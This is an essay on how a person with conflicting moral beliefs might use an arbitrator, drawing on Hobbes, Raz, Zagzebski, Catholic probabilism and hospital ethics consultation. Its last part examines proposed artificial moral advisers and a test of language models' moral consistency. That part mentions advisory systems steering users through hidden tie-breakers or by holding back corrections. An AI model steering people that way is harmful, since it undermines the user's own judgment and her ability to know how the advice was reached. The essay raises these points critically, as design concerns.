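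The same paper points out that someone who suspends judgment because the evidence looks balanced does have a view. She disagrees with a peer who has made up his mind, as an agnostic disagrees with an atheist, so her lack of a settled opinion is not enough reason to defer to him. Whether she should defer depends largely on why she is torn. If she is tired, or likes omelettes too much to think clearly about them, a friend without that problem may judge much better. If the considerations really are close, the friend faces the same difficulty, and she should give his confidence less weight. In the kidney study, people's answers were least stable when the choice was close by their own standards, so being torn may often be a sign that the question is hard.

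She could find out more by asking several people separately. If nearly all of them condemn caged eggs, the problem is probably in her own thinking. If they are split much as she is, deferring to the first one she asks would repeat Eleanor's mistake. They also need to differ in upbringing and interests, because people who share these may agree for that reason alone, as nearly all of Huck's neighbours would have.

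Deferring to an earlier self doesn't solve the problem. Howell imagines a man with amnesia who discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong. Howell finds it problematic for the man to readopt the belief on that basis alone. A woman who can't decide about eggs could look up what she thought last month, but unless she judged under better conditions then, she would only add another judgment from the same unreliable source.

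### Choosing an expert with beliefs that conflict

Suppose the woman decides to trust one of two friends. Anna accepts s1, s3, s4, s5 and s7, so she condemns both caged eggs and factory-farmed pork. Ben accepts s2, s3, s5, s6 and s7, so he finds both acceptable. Each friend is consistent and shares five of the woman's seven beliefs, so she can't choose between them by who agrees with her more. If she gives extra weight to s4, Anna will seem wiser, and if she gives it to s2, Ben will, so in choosing a friend she would be choosing which of those beliefs to keep.

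Setting aside the disputed beliefs doesn't help the woman, because Anna and Ben both accept the three that remain (s3, s5 and s7). She needs other evidence, and McGrath suggests looking at past disagreements. If the woman has usually come round to Anna's view on matters such as prisons and lying, and Anna has seldom come round to hers, the woman has some reason to expect that she will come round to Anna's view on eggs too. This test doesn't rely on s2 or s4. But Anna may simply be persuasive, or the woman may admire her. The record would be stronger evidence if the woman had changed her mind through her own experiences, when Anna wasn't there. Even then, Anna may be wise about prisons without having any particular insight into hens.

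She can also compare her friends with Firth's observer without first deciding between s2 and s4. If Ben raises pigs, he has a financial interest in thinking pork is permissible. Anna may have no money at stake, but if she has campaigned against farms for ten years, she would also find it hard to change her mind. Each probably knows things about farming that the other doesn't. If these comparisons and the record of past disagreements favour the same friend, the woman has a reason to give that friend's opinion more weight. If they don't, deciding which friend to trust is at least as hard for her as deciding which belief to keep.

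On Street's view, a friend who disagrees with the values of someone with inconsistent moral beliefs could still be the right person for her to ask. Ben might think that caged eggs are all right and yet, because he has known her since school, be able to tell her honestly that s2 is the belief she should give up.

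## What would make outside arbitration legitimate

Suppose Anna is right that there is something wrong with making animals suffer for food. Then the woman who accepts both s2 (there is nothing wrong with it) and s4 (buying eggs from caged hens is wrong) would do well to believe her, but it doesn't follow that Anna is entitled to settle the matter. If the woman goes on believing s2, she is mistaken, but she hasn't disobeyed anyone. Players have to accept a football referee's penalty decision even when it is wrong, but a spectator who saw exactly what happened has no say. Someone who arbitrates between another person's moral beliefs needs authority like the referee's, and it isn't obvious where it would come from.

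### Command and counsel

Thomas Hobbes took up a similar problem in *Of Counsell*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). People use the same words, "Do this", both to command and to advise. Someone who commands expects obedience simply because he wills it, whereas someone who gives counsel offers reasons based on the hearer's benefit. Hobbes argued that nobody is obliged to follow counsel, because a person who ignores it harms only himself. But if he covenants to follow it, the counsel turns "into the nature of a Command".

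An adviser similarly becomes an arbitrator when the woman agrees to treat his answer as final. Her case differs from Hobbes's in two ways. He thought people command for their own benefit, whereas an arbitrator is supposed to serve the person who asks. Also, if she ignores good advice about eggs, most of the harm falls on the hens rather than on her.

Hobbes also wrote that a good counsellor has no interests that conflict with those of the person he advises, reasons plainly without stirring up the passions, and sticks to subjects he has studied for a long time. Hobbes recommended hearing counsellors one at a time, because it is easier to interrupt a single speaker and test his reasons. He considered a counsellor who serves his own interest corrupt, even if the advice is good, just as a judge who takes money for a just sentence is not a just judge.

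### Raz's service conception

A more basic worry is that nobody should let another person's decision replace her own. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, discusses the philosopher Robert Wolff's claim that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, and the reply by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz called his theory the service conception, because it makes authority legitimate only if it serves the people subject to it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, divides the theory into three conditions:

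- Dependence: the authority bases its directives on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the person.
- Normal justification: she would conform better to those reasons by following the directives than by relying on her own judgment.
- Independence: on this matter, conforming to those reasons is more important than deciding for herself.

A directive that meets these conditions gives her a pre-emptive reason, which replaces her own weighing rather than adding to it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz illustrated this with two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator is supposed to decide based on the reasons that apply to them. If they weighed his decision alongside those same reasons, they would count the reasons twice.

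The woman could get more answers wrong by second-guessing a good arbitrator. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the arbitrator is right 80% of the time, she is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of questions, and he is right in about 73% of those disagreements. If she always follows him, she is right on 80% of questions. If she overrules him in a random half of their disagreements, she is right on only 70%.

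She gains by overruling him only if she can tell which verdicts are mistaken, and sometimes she can. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. If adding whole numbers gives a fraction, anyone can see that the answer is wrong, but they may have to redo the sum to notice a much larger error. Similarly, if an arbitrator told the woman that s2 and s4 were both true, she could reject his verdict without weighing anything.

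Kirby explains that for Raz, whether someone has a reason to act is a fact that does not depend on what she believes. The reasons that "already apply" to a person are therefore not the same as her commitments, and an arbitrator could serve the woman's reasons while disregarding most of what she thinks about animals. A minister who told Huckleberry Finn to hand over Jim would fail Raz's test, even if the verdict fitted Huck's principles, because Huck had better reason to protect his friend.

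According to Kirby, Raz thought that consent usually expresses a person's attitude to an authority that is already legitimate, and can make an authority legitimate only in marginal cases. Many critics think this account is incomplete. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification condition is not an adequate test of whether political authorities are legitimate. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that someone may have excellent reasons to do what an expert tells her, although the expert has no right to demand it. That seems true of Anna. Her better judgment could make it sensible for the woman to follow her, but Anna would have grounds for complaint only if the woman had agreed to do so. Raz's conditions therefore help the woman decide whether to accept an arbitrator, and Hobbes's covenant explains how a particular person becomes her arbitrator.

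Kirby reports that Raz revised parts of his account in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), where he held that the people subject to an authority must be able to know that it is legitimate, because they can't reliably follow an authority they can't reliably identify. Kirby points out that people might also conform to reason because they fear punishment or are manipulated, without believing that anyone has legitimate authority. He suggests that Raz was thinking of people who deliberately use an authority to act better, so that their own judgment still directs them to it. But he finds passages elsewhere in Raz's work that conflict with this reading.

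The requirement that legitimacy be knowable seems right for private arbitration, though it is hard to meet. McGrath worried that nobody can independently check a moral expert's record. An arbitrator might therefore meet all three of Raz's conditions without the woman being able to know it, and on the 2006 version he would then have no authority over her.

### Believing on authority

Raz was writing about what people should do, but the woman also wants to know what to believe. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's theory to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, as Baril explains in a review of the same name. If an authority believes something, that gives a person a reason to believe it, and this reason replaces her other reasons. A person may treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that a belief she takes from him is more likely to survive her later reflection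 than one she works out for herself. On this account even a thermometer can be an authority, and so can a religious community.

Zagzebski argues that we have to trust our senses and memory or live with inner conflict, because we can't check them without relying on them. Other people have similar faculties, so if we treat like cases alike, we should trust those people too and let some of them judge in our place. Baril doubts the step from trusting oneself to trusting others. Someone who trusts herself because she will get a cupcake for doing so has no reason to trust Joe, however similar his faculties are. Likewise, someone who trusts herself to avoid inner conflict has a reason to trust Joe only if that would also help her avoid it.

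Other critics object to pre-emption itself. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that it gives problematic results when a person already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. The woman believes s4 because of how caged hens live. If Anna believes s4 for the same reason, and the woman treats her as an authority, pre-emption requires the woman to rely on Anna instead of on what she herself knows about hens, which looks like a loss. Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority: Preemption or Proper Basing?*, argues that a person who has reasons for a belief but doesn't use them is no longer justified in holding it.

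The worry about counting reasons twice is also weaker for belief than for action. A canteen either orders caged eggs or doesn't, but confidence comes in degrees, so the woman can combine Anna's opinion with her own without double-counting the reasons they have both considered. If Anna has considered everything the woman has and weighs it better, the woman's own weighing will add very little, and the result will be close to pre-emption. Even then, she should keep some doubt, since Anna can be wrong.

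Zagzebski also counts moral and religious authorities among those a person may believe. *Epistemic Authority: The Error of 'Liberal Protection' and the Value Alternative* objects that accepting someone's descriptive judgments does not automatically justify accepting their imperatives. A vet may know what a caged hen feels but be no better than the woman at judging whether an omelette is worth the hen's suffering.

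### What a person should decide for herself

Raz's independence condition rules out authority where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. For example, even if a matchmaker could reliably pick happier marriages, many people would rather choose for themselves. Baril suspects that moral and religious beliefs are similar, at least for some people. She thinks that understanding one's reasons for such beliefs, and reaching the beliefs through that understanding, is an important part of living well.

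This argument is more persuasive for some moral questions than for others. Someone who decides for herself how much of her life to give to her work suffers much of the harm if she decides badly. If the woman decides for herself whether a hen's suffering matters, she has the satisfaction of making up her own mind, but the hens suffer most of the harm if she is wrong.

However, her beliefs affect the hens only through what she buys, so she could let someone else decide what she buys and go on thinking about s2 and s4, as the canteen manager does when he leaves the choice of eggs to the head teacher. Similarly, judges often apply laws they would have voted against, and committee members who lose a vote carry out the policy without changing their opinion. Letting an arbitrator settle only the action takes account of both the danger to others, which is a reason to let a better judge decide what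 she does, and the value of understanding, which is a reason to keep working out her beliefs herself.

This arrangement doesn't make her beliefs consistent, and she needs them for more than shopping, such as voting on farm regulations or telling her children what she thinks of bullfighting. She also can't be sure that the question will stay open. The beef experiments suggest that conduct can change belief, so after a few years of following a verdict in favour of caged eggs, she might believe s2 without ever having decided to.

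### Probabilism

Catholic theologians had a detailed theory of how to settle what to do while leaving the moral question open. Someone unsure whether an act was a sin could ask a confessor, who could consult handbooks, but the theologians behind the handbooks often disagreed. As Schuessler (2026) explains in *Probabilitas*, theologians called an opinion "probable" if sufficient reasons or competent authorities supported it, so an opinion and its opposite could both be probable. The usual rule was to follow the more probable opinion or the one safer for the soul. In 1578 Bartolomé de Medina, a professor at Salamanca, wrote that a person may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite is more probable. This doctrine, probabilism, soon spread through most of Catholic theology.

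According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism*, most probabilists thought that five or six wise and learned theologians could make an opinion probable if they had reached it independently. One theologian of very exceptional authority could also be enough, but any number of writers who merely collected other people's opinions could not. The doubter could follow the more permissive view even if she thought the stricter one more likely to be true, as long as she wasn't morally certain of the stricter one. She could be sure that this was allowed because of a general principle, such as that a doubtful law does not bind.

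Probabilists also had a rule about consistency. Suppose a priest doesn't know whether a Friday, when Catholics were forbidden meat, has ended at midnight. The rule forbids him to eat meat on the grounds that Friday is probably over and also put off his evening prayers on the grounds that it probably isn't. But the rule applies to a single occasion, so it might not stop someone from relying on s2 this week and on s4 the next.

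In 1656 Blaise Pascal attacked probabilism in the *Provincial Letters*, satirical pamphlets in which a monk explains Jesuit teaching to the narrator. The monk says that one serious theologian's opinion is enough to make a view probable, and that a confessor must absolve a penitent who has followed a probable opinion even if the confessor disagrees with it. He also quotes a Jesuit who allowed theologians to give advice contrary to their own opinion if it suited the questioner better.

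The number of authorities who must approve an act greatly affects how easily a person can get permission for it. Suppose twenty theologians judge independently, and each has a 10% chance of permitting an act. The chance that at least one permits it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, but the chance that at least five do is only about 4%. If one is enough, a person who keeps asking can get permission for nearly anything.

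Alexander VII condemned Pascal's letters in 1657, but in 1665 and 1666 he also condemned various lax propositions. In 1679 Innocent XI condemned laxism itself, the view that people may safely follow even a slightly probable opinion in favour of liberty. In 1690 Alexander VIII condemned the opposite extreme, the view that people may not follow even the most probable opinion in favour of liberty. Probabilism survived, though many theologians had turned against it. *Christian Moral Principles* notes that the Church has never formally approved or rejected it. The book says probabilism arose because people with a doubtful conscience were expected to find an authoritative solution and obey it, but the authorities disagreed.

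Probabilism had more respectable uses than the ones Pascal mocked. Schuessler points out that it let people who disagreed act together on an opinion that some of them thought less justified, as long as a reasonable person could hold it. It probably also protected some anxious penitents from harsh confessors. But its supporters argued mainly that a law does not bind people until the legislator has made it sufficiently clear, and that argument doesn't fit the woman's question. If making hens suffer is wrong because of what they go through, it is wrong whether or not anyone has announced a law against it.

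The doctrine was also most dangerous to people who had no say in choosing the authorities. Schuessler reports that the jurist Juan de Solórzano Pereira used it to justify Spain's continued presence in the Americas, and that Diego de Avendaño discussed the enslavement of Black Africans in the same terms without giving a clear answer. Probabilists made an exception for cases where their doctrine would affect others' established rights, but this protected only people whose rights the authorities already recognised.

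Probabilism does badly by Raz's test. If a person follows an opinion she thinks is less likely to be true, it can't be because she expects it to help her better do what she has reason to do. And none of the theologians is her arbitrator if she may hear them all and then pick the one who allows what she wants.

### Ethics consultation in hospitals

Many hospitals have ethics consultants or committees that help when patients, families and staff disagree about treatment or can't decide. Their professional standard discourages them from imposing a verdict. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, which first published the standard in 1998, rejected two approaches. A consultant who takes the "authoritarian" approach makes the moral decision in place of the people entitled to make it. One who takes the "pure facilitation" approach tries only to get everyone to agree, so he might let a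 family and a doctor agree to override a competent patient's refusal of treatment. The society recommended "ethics facilitation" instead. The consultant works out what the conflict is about, makes sure everyone involved is heard, explains which options are acceptable given the law, hospital policy and professional ethics, and helps people choose among them.

The main reason for this approach is that patients have different values and religions and are entitled to make medical decisions based on them. A consultant may know more ethics than anyone else in the room, but that doesn't give him the right to decide whether someone else accepts a ventilator.

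Some bioethicists think the standard requires too little of consultants. In 2011 David Adams and William Winslade discussed a newborn with trisomy 18, a severe chromosomal condition, whose carers had to decide whether to forgo feeding through a tube in the stomach. Law, policy and professional standards did not make clear whether that option was acceptable. A consultant in such a case has to judge the limits of acceptable choice himself rather than just report them. Withholding an opinion from frightened parents who ask for one is also not obviously respectful. He could give it as an adviser, though exhausted and overwhelmed parents may treat anything he says as a ruling.

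Most consultations concern conflicts between people, but the method can also help someone in conflict with herself. A woman deciding for her unconscious father might believe that doctors should always respect a patient's wishes, and also that they should never stop treatment that keeps someone alive. If he had said he wouldn't want a ventilator, she couldn't act on both beliefs. The consultant could help her decide what happens to him without telling her which belief is false, and she might go home still unsure which one is.

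### Conditions for a legitimate arbitrator

The table lists seven conditions someone might place on an arbitrator. Several come from the literature on authority, but the judgments about which are necessary depend on the arguments below. The list is for private arbitration between an adult's own beliefs, and a court or government would need a different one.

| Condition | Where it comes from | Verdict on what to do | Verdict on what to believe |
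|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and a right to withdraw | Hobbes on covenants; Raz gives consent a small role | Necessary, but she can bind herself for a time | Necessary throughout |
| Starting from her commitments | Reflective equilibrium | Helpful | Necessary |
| Disclosing other consistent outcomes | Formal models of reflective equilibrium | Helpful | Necessary unless she waives it |
| Reasons she can check | Hobbes on good counsel | Helpful | Necessary |
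| No stake in the result | Hobbes on good counsel | Necessary if the stake is material | Necessary if the stake is material |
| Reversibility | Ordinary prudence | Helpful | Necessary |
| Later endorsement | Zagzebski | Weak evidence | Weak evidence, but lasting rejection reopens the question |

Consent is necessary because superior judgment alone doesn't give anyone the standing to settle what another adult believes. But a right to withdraw seems to undermine that consent. If the woman can withdraw as soon as she hears a verdict she dislikes, she can go from one arbitrator to the next in search of a more lenient one. For actions, she can solve this by agreeing beforehand to follow the verdict for a fixed period, such as the length of an egg contract. But nobody can promise to keep believing something regardless of what they later learn. She can promise to consider the verdict fairly, but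 she must remain free to reconsider both the verdict and her trust in the arbitrator.

An arbitrator who ignores a person's moral commitments may give her true beliefs, but he replaces her views without settling the conflict between them. So he should start from what she accepts. He can go beyond that, because someone like Jonathan Edwards, who defended everlasting punishment, could have commitments that all need correcting. If the arbitrator brings in a value that she doesn't hold, he should say so.

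She also needs to know if other consistent outcomes were available, because choices hidden in a formal procedure can determine which one she gets. If she asked only what her beliefs imply, she hasn't agreed to let someone choose for her. With a long list of beliefs, nobody could describe every outcome, but the arbitrator can describe those that did about as well as the one he chose and differ on something she cares about. Someone who is tired of the question might reasonably tell the arbitrator to just pick one, and then he may choose without listing the alternatives. When two people hire an arbitrator to divide an inheritance, they don't normally expect him to describe every fair division he considered.

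Even if the verdict replaces her own weighing, she can use the arbitrator's reasons to look for clear mistakes without weighing everything again. If he condemns pork because she has never thought it acceptable to harm animals for food, she can point out that he has overlooked s7, which allows harming animals in order to feed the hungry. Unlike an unexplained verdict, reasons also help her connect a new belief with her others. She can manage without reasons for a decision about action, just as two friends who can't agree on a restaurant may fairly toss a coin.

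No arbitrator is completely neutral about food, since a vegetarian has convictions and a meat-eater has habits. If these were disqualifying, the woman could never find an arbitrator, so it seems enough for him to declare them. A financial stake is a better reason to disqualify him, because it would still influence him even if the arguments changed his mind. It is also one of the few things about a moral judge that she can check without relying on her own moral judgment.

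Reversibility matters because any arbitrator can be wrong. Keeping a verdict on belief reversible requires little more than a record of what she gave up and why, so that she can return to s2 if she later finds a better argument for it. Reversibility can't be a condition of every verdict on action, because some choices, such as withdrawing a ventilator, can't be undone whoever makes them. The other conditions matter more in those cases.

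### Later endorsement

An arbitrator might defend his verdict on the grounds that the woman now agrees with it. Her agreement carries some weight under Zagzebski's test, which is whether a belief will survive the person's own conscientious reflection. But whatever changed her belief may also have changed how she reflects. For example, someone could secretly give her a drug that made her grateful for any verdict. A drug may not even be necessary, since many people in the Swedish park defended the opposite of their own views without anyone trying to persuade them.

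Even honest, unhurried reflection may not settle which verdict a person should endorse. The essay *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* imagines almost ideal conditions for such reflection, with plenty of time, simulated experiments and a superintelligent AI adviser designed to be neutral about values. The adviser would still have to choose its words and methods, and those choices could influence the result, as could the order in which the person met new considerations. If she adopted very different values in different runs of the process, there would be no uniquely correct account of what she values. She could sincerely endorse s1 in one run and s2 in another.

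Her endorsement is good evidence that the verdict is correct only if she would probably have rejected an incorrect one. Suppose she is 60% confident at first that the arbitrator is right. If she would endorse a correct verdict 90% of the time and an incorrect one 80% of the time, her endorsement should raise that confidence only to about 63%. If she would endorse an incorrect verdict only 20% of the time, it should rise to about 87%. People who have just spent a week with a persuasive arbitrator are probably closer to the first case.

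The philosopher John Christman suggests asking whether a person would object to how she came to hold a belief if she attended to it. This test would catch most secret manipulation. A thorough manipulator could still make her approve of the manipulation, so it helps if she also talks to people the manipulator has never met.

A verdict on how a person should act can be legitimate even if she does not later approve of it. People who lose an arbitration often think the decision was wrong, and may have to comply anyway. But if the verdict is about what she should believe, and she still rejects it after a fair trial, it has not settled the conflict.

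### Three arbitrators

Suppose the woman with the seven beliefs about animals considers three arbitrators.

Her friend Clara, an accountant, offers to work out where the woman's own beliefs lead. Clara reports that the woman should give up s1 and s4, which means that both the caged eggs and the factory-farmed pork are all right. She explains that this removes all three contradictions and keeps five of the seven beliefs. The woman checks every step and correctly finds no mistake. But Clara hasn't mentioned that giving up s2 and s6, or s1 and s2, would do the same. The woman had agreed only to a calculation, and she doesn't know that Clara also made a choice for her. Clara could put this right by describing the other two outcomes and asking whether the woman still wants her to choose.

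Ben, who raises pigs, does describe all three. He starts from her list, explains his reasons, tells her about his farm and says that she can change her mind at any time. Then he recommends the same outcome as Clara. His honesty about the farm is to his credit, but he still has a financial interest in s6. She can check his facts and his logic, but not whether he has given the right weight to an animal's suffering, which is where his interest is most likely to affect him. She would do better to treat him as an adviser, taking his arguments seriously but giving less weight to his own belief in them.

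Simon runs a free retreat on ethical living and makes no money from anyone's diet. He too describes all three outcomes, and the woman agrees in writing to accept his verdict. He decides that she should give up s2 and s6. On the fourth day she wants to go home and think. Simon reminds her of the agreement and tells her that second thoughts are the habit she came to break, and the other guests stop talking to her until she apologises. By the end of the month she rejects s2 and s6 and can explain why. She is grateful to him, and still is a year later.

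Simon's verdict may be true, and the woman now understands the reasons for it, but he had no right to hold her to a promise about what she would believe. Her gratitude is weak evidence that he was right, because a month of the same treatment from people who defended factory-farmed pork might have left her just as grateful to them. To test his reasons, she could spend time away from Simon and his guests, put s2 and s6 back on her list, and ask someone who disagrees with him to argue for both.

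## Advisory systems designed to work from a person's own values

Clara, the accountant, worked out where the woman's own beliefs about animals led and made a choice for her without mentioning it. Philosophers have proposed several computer systems that would do a similar job. These systems, called artificial moral advisers, would help a person make moral judgments. The ones in the table would start from the user's own values instead of a doctrine that the designer thinks correct. Nobody has yet built any of them in full.

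| Design | What goes in | What the system does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser that applies declared principles | Values the user states or selects, and facts about her options | Checks each option against her values | A recommendation or a ranked list |
| Personal language model | Her writings, messages and records of what she does | Infers what she values and how that has changed | Advice, with reasons and a degree of confidence |
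| Co-reasoner | Similar data, plus the kind of person she wants to become | Compares the person she is with the person she wants to be | Advice, which she and the system then discuss |
| Socratic assistant | Her own first answer to a moral question | Looks for faults in her facts, concepts and logic | Questions and objections, but no verdict |

### Applying declared principles

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an artificial adviser for people who fall short of their own standards. A shopper might want genuinely free-range eggs but have no time to find out which boxes qualify. She would tell the adviser that she cares about animal welfare, and it would gather the facts and name the eggs to buy. Giubilini and Savulescu modelled the adviser on Firth's ideal observer, except that its values come from the user, so all its advice has the form "if these are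 your principles, you ought to do this". A user who can't state her principles could answer questions about particular cases, and the system would work out rules from her answers. She could also choose a version that experts had prepared for, say, Catholics or utilitarians.

Giubilini and Savulescu call the adviser consistent because it would give the same advice whenever the principles and facts were the same, but its user's beliefs can still be inconsistent. Suppose the woman enters both s2 (there is nothing wrong with making animals suffer for food) and s4 (buying eggs from caged hens is wrong). If the system ranks her options by how well they comply with her standards, it will rank free-range eggs above caged ones, because buying free-range eggs violates neither belief. This advice is sensible, but it leaves her beliefs as they were. If she asks which belief to give up, the system can't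 rank the answers by her standards, because those standards are what she is asking about. The programmer would have to supply a rule for choosing between the beliefs.

They also argue that the adviser would help people reach reflective equilibrium, mainly by giving advice that they find hard to accept. In their example, a user enters utilitarian principles and the system advises her to give most of her income to charity. She might decide that she has a duty to give a great deal, settle for giving a third of her income, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much. The system only shows her that her beliefs conflict, and she decides which to revise. Such advice could be as useful as a good counterexample, but only when it seems wrong to her. If she liked omelettes and the system broke a tie in favour of s2, she might never reconsider the question.

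Giubilini and Savulescu would restrict what users can enter. A panel of moral experts would choose basic "moral filters" so that the system would not, for example, advise anyone to kill or steal. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that every filter favours some principles over others. A ban on racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses, and a ban on violence would rule out tackling an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that such exceptions are rare and that liberal societies already enforce some basic rules on everyone. *Limitations of Computational Morality* raises the prior question of whether there is any moral expertise to put into a machine. For the woman with the eggs, though, the tie-breaker is probably a bigger worry than the filters, because she can be told that the system won't advise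 on killing but may never find out how it weighed s2 against s4.

### Values that change

Liu and colleagues also doubt that a person has a stable set of values to enter. They argue that people partly construct their values in response to their situation and options, so no one is ever free of bias and able to report her "true" values. This fits the evidence that people reverse verdicts within a week. If the woman set up her adviser the day after watching a film about hens, it might base its advice on that day's values for years. Liu and colleagues add that it is unclear how the adviser could resolve a contradiction that arose when she changed her mind, even if she wanted above all to be consistent.

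Liu and colleagues think some variation in how a person makes moral judgments is useful. When people blame someone, they focus on the harm and who caused it, but when they praise someone, they care more about the motive. Many people assume that praise and blame should work the same way, and might ask an adviser to align them. Liu and colleagues think this would interfere with both practices, because people use blame to punish and praise to build relationships.

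Their objection is strong against a system that asks for a user's values only once. But the order effects in the trolley experiments show that not all instability is useful. An adviser could also make use of instability by asking the woman about caged eggs on five different days and showing her all five answers, which would give her a better idea of how far to trust any one of them.

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, accept that values change and propose a system, iSAGE, that would keep track of them. It would be a language model further trained on material about one person. That person would choose the material, which might include her reflections on ethics, social media posts, questionnaire answers and purchases. The system would tell her that someone who had made her past choices probably ranks certain values above others, and would therefore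 probably choose a certain option now. She could then reject this description of herself.

In one example, Alex cares about her family but has a new job that keeps her away from them. An advisory system would detect from her calendar and email that she was visiting them less often, and suggest video calls. It would also report that her career had become a higher priority relative to her family over the past year, and leave her to decide whether she wanted that.

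When several outcomes are equally consistent, the one iSAGE reaches would depend largely on the user's past. Suppose the woman has condemned caged eggs in three emails and bought them every week for ten years. The system will probably describe her as accepting s4 if it gives more weight to what she writes, but it may describe her as accepting s2 if it gives more weight to what she buys. Neither description would settle which belief she should give up. A model trained on everything Huckleberry Finn had ever said about right and wrong would very probably have advised him to hand over Jim.

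In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) asks which version of a person such a system should serve. The woman might set out to become someone who spares animals, then say a year later that she would rather enjoy her food without guilt. She may have grown wiser or merely given in to temptation. The system could hold her to her first aim, which Lang calls dropping anchor, or adopt the new one, which he calls chasing the horizon.

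In Lang's design, the system keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. If a generous host offers her meat, for example, she could ask whether to eat it. Lang admits that her picture of the person she wants to be may be vague, romanticised or even contradictory. He therefore wants the system to reason with her by pointing out where her stated values, hopes and conduct disagree, and asking whether she has really changed her mind. She would at least learn that she has a choice to make. But Lang also wants the system to resist radical changes unless she has a radical justification, which favours whatever she believed when she set it up. If she began with s2 and later came to doubt it, the system would make s2 harder to give up.

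### Asking questions instead of giving answers

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a Socratic assistant that would leave the final judgment to the user. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara 2021) develops this proposal into a system called SocrAI. The user gives a tentative answer to a moral question, and the assistant asks about the facts, concepts and reasoning behind it. It tells her what the main ethical theories imply, prompts her to imagine how other people think and feel, and warns her if her physical or mental state might affect her judgment. Once she has decided, it can suggest how to carry out her decision.

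Lara objects that users only have to accept or reject the result when an adviser applies their declared principles. They don't need to understand how the result follows from their values, so without the system they would judge no better than before they used it. He notes that Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, who proposed such an adviser in 2015, admitted that it might encourage deference more than deep reflection.

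With SocrAI, the woman herself would choose between s2 and s4, though the assistant could still influence her through its choice of questions. Lara considers it neutral about moral values because it applies only rules of good reasoning, but several critics doubt this. *AI Moral Enhancement* points out that the assistant is also supposed to check whether a judgment is ethically plausible, which seems to bring in some moral content. Giubilini and colleagues suspect that its emphasis on logical argument leaves too little room for emotion. Lang asks what would determine its questions and objections if it had no values.

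The details of the original design support the critics. That version would press users for an ultimate criterion behind all their judgments, which pluralists such as Marino would refuse to give. It would also alert users whose views differed greatly from common opinion. In Missouri, it would have alerted Huck when he decided to protect Jim. Even an assistant limited to the rules of reasoning could steer its users. Lara would not mind if SocrAI learned that the best way to make users more precise was to leave their mistakes uncorrected and follow their arguments to the end. Good teachers do this too, but it means the assistant sometimes withholds a correction for the sake of the result.

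A more practical difficulty is that many people would dislike being questioned so persistently. Lara concedes this and expects the assistant to suit only people who already think an examined life is worth the trouble. People who want a quick answer would probably stop using it.

In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai defend the Socratic approach by distinguishing two ways of learning from someone. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on his word, but if he points at the window, she sees the rain for herself. They want moral advisers to be "inspiration machines", which help users see things for themselves, rather than "authority machines", whose advice users simply follow. They fear that people who rely on an authority machine will lose the ability to judge, much as people who rely on satellite navigation lose their sense of direction.

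Landes and colleagues also argue that inspiration, unlike deference, doesn't depend on the source knowing anything. In another of their examples, Rahij jokes that Sonja, a biologist, has messed up the statistics in her new paper. She thinks back and realises that she has. Similarly, a language model's question might help a user find a contradiction in her beliefs whether or not the model understands morality.

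Phrasing output as a question is not enough to make a system an inspiration machine. "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can be an instruction, while an assertion can prompt someone to think. As Landes and colleagues acknowledge, much depends on whether the user treats the output as something to think about. Designers can therefore encourage users to treat a system as an adviser, but they can't prevent a tired or trusting user from treating it as an arbitrator.

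### Private data and outside influence

O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, describe a "moral psychologist function" that would suit someone with inconsistent beliefs. The system would look for patterns in the person's judgments, identify the principles behind them and point out apparent conflicts. They also warn that using artificial intelligence for moral self-improvement relies on sensitive moral data, can't escape outside influence, and may lead people to adopt beliefs without adequate reasons.

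A record of someone's moral conflicts would interest a blackmailer, an employer or a company selling something the person has moral doubts about, such as eggs. Giubilini and colleagues suggest keeping iSAGE on the user's own computer. This would reduce the risk of others obtaining the record, but it might mean using a smaller and less capable model.

Outside influence is harder to avoid. Even if the woman enters every value herself, other people have written the questions, chosen the training data and set the weights. Friends and priests influence people too, but she knows that a priest has a doctrine, whereas a system presented as working from her own values may seem neutral. If thousands of people used it, a hidden tie-breaker could also push them all the same way. Designers could reduce this problem by showing users the other outcomes that did equally well, as Clara should have done.

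A system might solve the third problem by explaining its advice, depending on the explanation. If iSAGE advises the woman to give up s4 because people with her record usually would, this explains its prediction but gives her no reason to think that s4 is false. Explaining what hens can feel, or what s2 would permit in other cases, would be more useful to her.

### Whether language models are consistent enough

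A Socratic assistant could be useful even if its own moral answers were inconsistent, as long as its questions were good. A system that gives verdicts needs to be more reliable, because otherwise the user would replace her own inconsistent beliefs with the system's.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested three language models on four moral scenarios. For each scenario they wrote three prompts that appealed to duties, three that appealed to consequences and three that appealed to virtues, making 36 in all. They translated the answers into formal logic, with help from another language model and human annotators, then checked for contradictions between each pair of answers to the same scenario and kind of appeal.

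The most striking result comes from a scenario in which a woman with late-stage dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. When the prompts appealed to duties, seven of the nine pairs of answers conflicted, a contradiction rate of 78%. Across the experiment, the figures reported for each model and scenario imply 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. Two-thirds of the groups had no conflicts.

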